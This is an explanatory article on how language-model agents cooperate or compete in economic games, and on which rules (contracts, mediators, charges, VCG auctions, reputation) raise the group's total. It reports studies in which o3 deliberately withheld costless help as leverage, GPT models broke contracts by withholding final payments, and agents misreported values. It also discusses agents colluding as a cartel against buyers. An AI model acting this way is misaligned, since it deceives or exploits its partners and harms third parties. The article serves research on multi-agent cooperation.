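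When the agents valued the good very differently, they stopped cooperating and played for themselves. In their written reasoning, agents without information about the other agent's valuation assumed it was the same as their own. This is another case of projection, which does no harm when the agents are alike but can hide the differences that make trade worthwhile in a negotiation.

### Changing the story

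Agents may also respond to how a game is described. In earlier research, people made different choices in the same game when it was presented as a Wall Street venture than when it was presented as a community effort. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) found that GPT-4 and LLaMa-2 adjusted their strategies both to the payoffs and to the story around them. If a new story changes an agent's choice while the payoffs stay the same, the original choice is poor evidence that the agent has a settled view about whether the total is fixed.

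Later work suggests that framing doesn't explain everything. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) rewrote the instructions of their main experiment as a story and tried them on two models, one that had cooperated in the main experiment and one that hadn't. Both behaved much as before.

### Free-riding with a correct belief

That experiment was a public goods game in which seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. The researchers multiplied the contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. With all seven in one group, each token contributed returns 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to every member, so the contributor loses about 0.77 tokens while the group as a whole gains 0.6.

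Agents could also join a group whose members could use another 20 tokens to reward or punish each other. If nobody rewards or punishes, each agent ends a round with 52 tokens when all contribute everything and 40 when nobody contributes.

| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 45.7 |
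| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |

The four models at the top are conventional language models. The other two families are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning can make agents less cooperative. Their results for o3-mini complicate this because its average contribution rose with its reasoning effort, although its payoff fell. A punishment takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target, so punishing can cancel out what the contributions added. The high-reasoning version of o3-mini and o1-preview had only one run each, and all these models are now old.

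A low total isn't evidence that agents believe the total is fixed, because agents that understand their incentives better may contribute less. In one explanation, o1-mini correctly noted that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff. Llama-3.3-70B, which contributed more, wrote that it would contribute everything to maximize the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". This was at least partly a mistake, because each token it contributed reduced its payoff unless the others responded, for instance by rewarding it, as it also hoped they would.

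The researchers gave the agents no goal, so o1-mini acted selfishly without being told to. It also wasn't asked to help the group, and an agent that ignores the total may behave differently when asked to consider it.

### Refusing to help when help is free

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told ten copies of a model to maximize the group's total revenue. Each agent started with some of 100 pieces of information and needed four particular pieces to complete a task worth $10,000. It could request pieces from the others, and a public list showed who had them. An agent that sent a piece kept its own copy and paid nothing. The best policy was to request everything needed, answer every request and submit finished tasks immediately. A program following this policy completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

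To find out why the models fell short, the researchers automated parts of the exchange. In one version, the system made all the requests and the agents only answered them. In another, the system answered all the requests and the agents only made them and submitted their tasks. The table shows the number of tasks completed as a share of the number the program completed.

| Model | Agents do everything | Requests automated | Answers automated |
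|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash answered requests well but was bad at making them or finishing its tasks. The o3 model was good at both of those but bad at answering requests. It did nearly as well as the program when the system answered every request, but very badly when the agents had to answer.

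Yadav and colleagues attribute o3's failure to deliberate withholding. In 39.3% of its private thoughts, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such thoughts. The evidence of deliberate withholding is weaker for o3-mini. It answered 94.6% of requests when the agents did everything, yet its output fell by two thirds when the system made the requests. Unwillingness to help can't easily explain that drop, and o3-mini may have had trouble handling so many requests at once.

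Ordinary selfishness doesn't explain o3's behavior either. Sending a piece didn't affect an agent's own revenue, so a selfish agent would have been indifferent, and the instructions would have given it a reason to help. But o3 treated the exchange as a negotiation in which it should get something for whatever it gave. That is close to a fixed-pie belief, though o3 may also have been trying to outperform the other agents.

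When the researchers paid agents a small bonus of $1,000 for each piece they shared, o3's output nearly tripled, to about half of what the program achieved. Spelling out the best policy raised o3's output by 83%. Hiding the other agents' revenues raised it by 22%, but that change also hid public messages and the agents' records of their own earlier thoughts, so the gain may not reflect rivalry.

### Wrong belief, selfishness or rivalry?

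Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026), in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*, distinguish two kinds of zero-sum thinking. In the first, an agent wants a high payoff for itself but believes that the world is zero-sum, so it plays for the worst case. In the second, a rivalrous agent wants its payoff to exceed its partner's, and it can want this even when it knows that the total varies. An ordinary selfish agent knows that the total varies and doesn't care how much its partner gets.

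These agents can all produce the same low total, but they should respond differently to the tests described above.

| Situation | Thinks the total is fixed | Selfish, knows the total varies | Rivalrous, knows the total varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides want the same outcome on an issue | May bargain it away | Asks for it | Asks for it only if its partner wouldn't gain more |
| Helping is free | Withholds help | Is indifferent | Withholds help |
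| Helping earns a small bonus | Withholds help if it expects to lose more than the bonus | Helps | Withholds help if its partner would gain more than the bonus |
| It learns how both sides can gain | Looks for joint gains | No change | No change |

Mistakenly playing for the worst case can raise the total. Suppose Alice and Bob can each share, grab or sabotage. The table shows Alice's payoffs, and Bob's follow the same pattern.

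| | Bob shares | Bob grabs | Bob sabotages |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice shares** | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| **Alice grabs** | 4 | 2.5 | 0 |
| **Alice sabotages** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Bob has no reason to sabotage, because sharing always gives him more. If Alice relies on this, they both grab and get 2.5 each. If both fear sabotage, they both share, because sharing guarantees at least 2, and each gets 3. But a grabber who meets a sharer gets 4, while the sharer gets 2. Hargreaves Heap and Seven prove that cautious players can do strictly better than equilibrium players in a substantial class of games, as long as both players have at least two actions and one has at least three. They also give examples where a cautious player does at least as well as an equilibrium player it meets.

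An experimenter can test whether a wrong belief causes a low total by giving agents better information without changing their goal. Erdogan and colleagues did this by telling agents their partners' exact values. Claude Sonnet 5 agents then achieved a higher total in the barter game, so missing information had been part of their problem. GPT-6 Sol agents achieved a lower total and made more extractive counteroffers, which suggests that their objective contributed to the low total.

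The experimenter can also change the agent's payoffs while keeping its information the same, as Yadav and colleagues did with the sharing bonus. Comparing an agent's offers in two classic games works similarly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In the dictator game, the other player has to accept. If an agent offers half in the ultimatum game and a tenth in the dictator game, most of its apparent generosity was an attempt to avoid rejection.

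In *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found that some models made very generous offers in the ultimatum game, but that their reasoning was about the risk of rejection. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) tested ten models in both games and found large differences between the models.

Neither game can separate rivalry from selfishness, because the total is fixed and whatever one player keeps, the other loses. A better test would let Alice choose between 5 for each player and 6 for herself with 10 for Bob. If she is selfish, she will take the 6, but if she mainly wants to beat Bob, she will choose 5 each. Alice can see both payoffs, so a mistaken belief about the total can't explain her choice.

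Many experiments don't separate these explanations. In the shared energy reserve, for example, agents may have taken too much because they gave little weight to the future or because they didn't understand how the reserve regrows. Similarly, Yao and colleagues' hint both explained that lower bids would help all the agents and told them to aim for such bids. Giving some agents only the explanation and others only the aim would show which they had been missing.

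## Which rules can raise the total?

A rule that only moves payoff from one agent to another can still raise the total, because it can change what the agents do. Suppose Alice and Bob share a resource that each can use moderately or heavily.

| | Bob: moderate | Bob: heavy |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: moderate** | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| **Alice: heavy** | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each agent does better by using the resource heavily, whatever the other does (7 instead of 5, or 2 instead of 1), so both do, and the total is 4. Now suppose they sign a contract that requires an agent to pay the other 3 if it alone uses the resource heavily.

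| | Bob: moderate | Bob: heavy |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: moderate** | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **Alice: heavy** | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |

The contract doesn't change the total in any cell, but it makes moderate use better whatever the other agent does (5 instead of 4, or 4 instead of 2). Both agents therefore choose moderate use, so the total rises from 4 to 10 and neither ever has to pay.

The payment must be above 2 to have this effect. At 1.5, each agent would still prefer heavy use if the other held back (5.5 instead of 5), but would hold back if the other used the resource heavily (2.5 instead of 2). One agent would then use the resource heavily while the other held back, for a total of 8.

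### Contracts and side payments

Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people can reach the best total by bargaining if property rights are clear and bargaining takes little time or money. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) surveys similar results for agents that learn by trial and error. Without property rights, two such agents may be unable to reach the best total, but suitable payments can let them reach it.

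Bargaining is harder when each agent harms many others. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), which models firms whose layoffs reduce one another's sales, notes that Coase acknowledged this limit. If 64 agents share a resource, they need either 2,016 agreements between pairs or one that all 64 sign. Each agent may prefer to stay out of an agreement and benefit from the others' restraint.

The agents also have to agree to the same contract. Suppose Alice promises on her own to pay Bob 3 if she is the only heavy user. Bob could promise her the same, and both would get 5, but he does better by promising her only 1.1. Alice then holds back whatever he does, because she gets 2.1 instead of 2 when he uses the resource heavily. Bob uses it heavily and gets 5.9, so the total is 8 instead of 10.

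Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie proved in 2005 that one-sided promises of payment don't produce cooperation in games like this one, as Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *CoopEval*. Later work, including *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025), has therefore studied payments that agents build up in steps or that take effect only once the others accept them.

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, proved that when agents can see the full state of their game and choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total payoff. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the agents' plans remain an equilibrium from every point in the game onward, which rules out empty threats. Most of the gains may still go to one side.

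Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested contracts between language-model agents in a board game in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*. Two agents cross a small grid of mostly red and blue squares, and each step uses up a chip of the square's color. One agent starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20, plus 5 for each chip it has left, while one that gets stuck scores nothing. Giving away a chip therefore lowers an agent's score by 5 if it finishes, but may add about 70 to the score of a partner that would otherwise be stuck.

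The agents could promise to pay for each other's steps, but could break these promises. Six models, each playing against a copy of itself, achieved 77% of the maximum total on average. When the agents could first negotiate a contract that a program enforced, the average rose to 89%.

The form of the contract mattered most on boards where neither agent could finish alone. Both agents finished 61% of the time without a contract and 79% of the time with a contract enforced by a program. When the contract was in ordinary language and another model interpreted it at each move, both finished only 46% of the time. Agents with these ordinary-language contracts seem to have relied on them too much, though the contracts usually covered too few squares. They proposed about half as many additional trades as agents with program-enforced contracts.

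On boards where only one agent could finish alone, enforced contracts raised the weaker agent's score by 68% but did not significantly change the stronger agent's. A stronger agent that foresaw this would have little reason to sign. Most of the six models played each board only once per contract type, and none of them is recent.

### When nobody enforces the contract

The board-game contracts that worked best were carried out automatically. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studied contracts that the agents could break, in which a caterer and a customer agree on deliveries and payments over 11 weeks. The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol on 180 prepared contracts, with a program as the other party. In one version, the program kept to the contract as long as the model did.

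The rate at which the models broke their contracts with this cooperative program ranged from 16% of games for Gemini as the caterer to 90% for GPT as the customer. GPT typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the food. Making the contracts easier to fulfill didn't reduce the violations, so difficulty doesn't explain them.

Withholding the last payment only moves money from the caterer to the customer. But a caterer that expects this has less reason to deliver, and lost deliveries lower the total. GPT gained about 22 by cheating as the customer, ending with an average of 366 compared with 344 for a program that kept its side of the contract. That program ended with only 144 when the caterer never delivered, so a customer that can't get a caterer to deliver could lose about 200.

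When the researchers told the models not to break a contract first, or told them they would meet the same partner again, violations fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models' own payoffs also fell, so an owner may prefer not to give such an instruction. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem with shared resources. An agent that respects a common limit soon loses out to agents that don't, so its owner can't solve the problem alone. A framework that covers all the agents has to enforce the limit.

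Enforcement also can't fix a bad contract. When the models negotiated their own catering contracts, about 15% failed to benefit both sides. In one setting where prices and deliveries were very uncertain, only three of nine pairings of models reached contracts that benefited both sides on average.

### Mediators that act for the agents

A mediator can raise the total without any payments, which is useful if the agents have nothing to pay with. Suppose Alice and Bob can each let a mediator choose for them. The mediator announces in advance that it will choose moderate use for both if they both delegate, and heavy use for an agent that delegates alone.

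If Bob delegates, Alice gets 5 by delegating too and at most 2 by not delegating, because the mediator then chooses heavy use for Bob. If Bob doesn't delegate, the mediator makes the same choice for Alice that she would have made herself. So Alice never loses by delegating, and neither does Bob. If both delegate, the total is 10.

The agents must be able to trust the mediator to follow its announced plan, and the mediator must control what they do once they have delegated. It also needs a response to agents that stay out, and in a large group that response can harm the agents that delegated. In the earlier road network with 18 drivers, each driver's cost is 300 if nobody uses the free link and 360 if everybody does. If 17 drivers let a mediator keep them on the old routes, the last driver can take the link and reduce their own cost to 190. The mediator can prevent this by threatening to send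 everyone over the link if anyone stays out, but then a single driver who still refuses to delegate raises the cost for each of the others from 300 to 360.

### Charges equal to the harm

An operator can instead charge each agent for the harm it does to the others, which economists call a Pigouvian tax. *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives the example of a factory that has to compensate the people its pollution harms. The factory will keep running only if its profits exceed the cost of the pollution.

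Take the crowded service from earlier, where each of *n* users gets 10 − *n*. With free entry, nine agents join and get 1 each, although the total would be highest, at 25, with five. Each user lowers the payoff of the *n* − 1 others by 1, so the operator charges it *n* − 1. An agent then gains from joining only if

10 − *n* − (*n* − 1) = 11 − 2*n*

is positive, which means that five agents join. Each pays 4 and keeps 1, and the operator collects 20.

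The total has risen from 9 to 25, but the operator holds 20 of it, and the four agents that left now get nothing. If the operator divides the 20 equally among all nine agents, the users get about 3.2 each and the others about 2.2, so every agent is better off than before. The refund mustn't depend on whether an agent uses the service, because a refund tied to use would partly cancel the charge.

To set the right charge, the operator needs to know how many agents are using the service and how much each one harms the others. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025) analyzes charges based on the agents' current harm and shows that worse equilibria can persist under them. Share and Hoard, where two agents each pool their GPUs or keep them, is a simple case. The total is 8 if both share, 4 if both hoard and 3 if only one shares. If each agent pays for the harm it does, it gains from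 a change exactly when the total rises. When both are hoarding, neither gains by sharing alone, because the total would fall from 4 to 3.

A program can also learn how much to tax or subsidize each agent. In *LOPT* (2023), a central planner trained by reinforcement learning sets these amounts according to each agent's effect on the others. This reduced the conflict between individual and group interests in simulations, but the agents were not language models.

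### Agents that misreport their values

Often only the agents know how much a delay harms them, so the operator has to ask. If the charges go to the agents who suffer the delay, they gain by exaggerating the harm. The auction for places in a queue avoided this problem by charging each user only for the loss its bid caused the others. This is an example of the VCG method, named after William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves.

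Suppose one GPU is free tonight, and it is worth 10 to Alice and 6 to Bob. Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payments, Alice gets it and pays 6, which is what it would have been worth to Bob if she weren't there. Her gain of 4 equals what her presence adds to the total. *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming* (2025) gives this equality as a general property of VCG payments. Alice would still pay 6 if she reported a value of 20, and she would lose the GPU if she reported 5. If Bob reported 12, he would win and pay 10 for something worth 6 to him.

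*A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2026) applies the method to a resource that agents can divide as finely as they like. Truthful reporting is again each agent's best choice whatever the others report, so the operator can find the division with the highest total. But two agents can gain by lying together. If Bob reports zero, Alice pays nothing, and they can share the 6 that the operator loses.

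Language-model agents don't always report truthfully, even under rules that make honesty their best strategy. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) found that their truthfulness in a VCG auction depended on the model. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) studied rules that assign workers to jobs or pupils to schools from ranked lists, without payments. These rules generally produced more efficient assignments than free negotiation, and the agents reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people do. However, the agents weren't always more truthful under one rule where lying never helps than under another where it sometimes does.

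### Repeated play and reputation

Agents that meet repeatedly can sustain a high total without a contract, a mediator or an operator. Suppose Alice and Bob both use their resource moderately until one of them uses it heavily, after which both use it heavily forever. Let *γ* again be the discount factor, the weight of a payoff one round later. An agent that keeps to the plan gets 5 in every round, worth 5/(1 − *γ*) in all. An agent that breaks it gets 7 once and 2 in every later round, worth 7 + 2*γ*/(1 − *γ*). Keeping to the plan is at least as good if

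5 ≥ 7(1 − *γ*) + 2*γ*, or *γ* ≥ (7 − 5)/(7 − 2) = 0.4.

So the agents need more patience if cheating is more tempting or the punishment is milder. The same condition holds if *γ* is instead the probability of another round.

This is an instance of the folk theorem. If agents are patient enough, they can sustain any possible average payoffs that give each agent more than it could get if the others tried to minimize its payoff. That includes 5 each, but also 4 each if Alice and Bob take turns as the heavy user. Using the resource heavily in every round is also an equilibrium, so repetition makes a high total possible but doesn't guarantee it.

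The agents must also be able to see what the others did, and they mustn't know which round is the last. If they know, each will choose heavy use in that round because nobody can punish it afterward. They then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. Punishing may also lower the punisher's own payoff, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that each agent may then prefer to leave the punishing to others.

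If agents keep changing partners, strangers can punish a cheater as long as they can see its record. But if the record shows only that an agent used a resource heavily, they can't tell whether it was cheating its partner or punishing a partner that had cheated. They would need to see the partner's record too. Reputation also requires lasting identities, and Wyse and colleagues note that AI agents may not have them, since anyone can start and stop them.

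### Comparing the rules

Tewolde and colleagues compared these approaches, except for charges, in four games. The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure as the game of moderate and heavy use. In the public goods game, three agents decide whether to contribute to a pot that grows by half before they divide it equally. In the traveler's dilemma, two agents each name a price from 2 to 5. Both receive the lower price, but the agent that named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less, so each wants to name a price slightly below the other's. In the trust game, one agent decides whether to invest more money with another, which decides whether to share the proceeds.

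The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They told each agent to maximize its own points and had the models play in every combination. When the rules allowed contracts or mediators, each agent proposed a contract or mediator, and the agents then voted on the proposals. An agent could still reject the winning contract or decline to delegate to the winning mediator.

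In the table, 0% is the average payoff if everyone acts selfishly and 100% is the average if everyone cooperates fully.

| Rule | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Reputation, including records of past partners | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Reputation, own record only | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
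| Repeated play with the same partner | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Mediator | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contract | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that contracts, mediators, repeated play and the fuller form of reputation can all support full cooperation in equilibrium. The large differences in the table therefore come from how well the agents used the rules. The extra records should have helped agents tell cheating from punishment, but agents cooperated less when they had them. Mediators did worse than contracts partly because GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate.

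In another simulation, users gradually switched to the models that earned more. The total rose to at least 99% of full cooperation with repeated play, mediators or contracts, and fell to 2% without any rule. So competition between models can raise the total if the rules make cooperation profitable.

The ranking depends on the kind of game. In a stag hunt, which has the same structure as Share and Hoard, full cooperation was worth 5 to each agent. The average payoff was 3.7 without a rule, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediators, 4.8 with repeated play and 4.9 to 5.0 with reputation. Agents in a stag hunt already want to cooperate if they expect their partners to, so they may need reassurance more than payments. In all these games, contracts were fully binding once the agents accepted them. The catering experiment suggests that contracts would do much worse without enforcement.

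### The same tools in the hands of a cartel

Any rule that helps agents cooperate can also help them cooperate against others, a risk that Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier market where the price is 12 − *Q*, a seller gains 2.25 by breaking the agreement to restrict supply. A contract that made a seller pay its partner more than that for breaking the agreement would keep the price high. The buyers would lose 14, while the sellers together would gain only 4.

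A mediator that sets both sellers' quantities would have the same effect. So would a threat to return to competition, if the sellers are patient enough. Courts generally won't enforce a price-fixing agreement, but a contract that runs as code doesn't need a court. The buyers' losses would count if the buyers were parties to the contract, though there may be too many of them to negotiate. If they aren't parties, an authority has to act for them.

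### When the total really is fixed

Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, divide 100 GPU-hours, each worth 1 to either of them. They can pay each other or let a mediator choose the division, and an operator can charge for the hours and refund the money, but the total remains 100. A new rule that gives Alice more than she expects without it gives Bob less, so he will refuse it. Repeated play can't help them either, because no outcome is better for both that they could sustain with threats. An outsider can impose a fairer division, but only by taking from one agent what it gives to the other.

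When agents bargain over a single resource, such as a dollar, they may fail to agree and lose the whole gain, as in the bike sale. A rule that decides the outcome at once, such as a coin toss, can therefore raise the total, even though Wyse and colleagues describe this kind of bargaining as inherently zero-sum.

Even when the total can vary, rules can't raise it above what the resource allows. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five language-model agents managed a shared fishery and could propose, vote on and carry out their own rules. When fish were plentiful, all five survived 22.5 percentage points more often with self-government than without it, but this advantage disappeared when the harvest alone couldn't feed them all.
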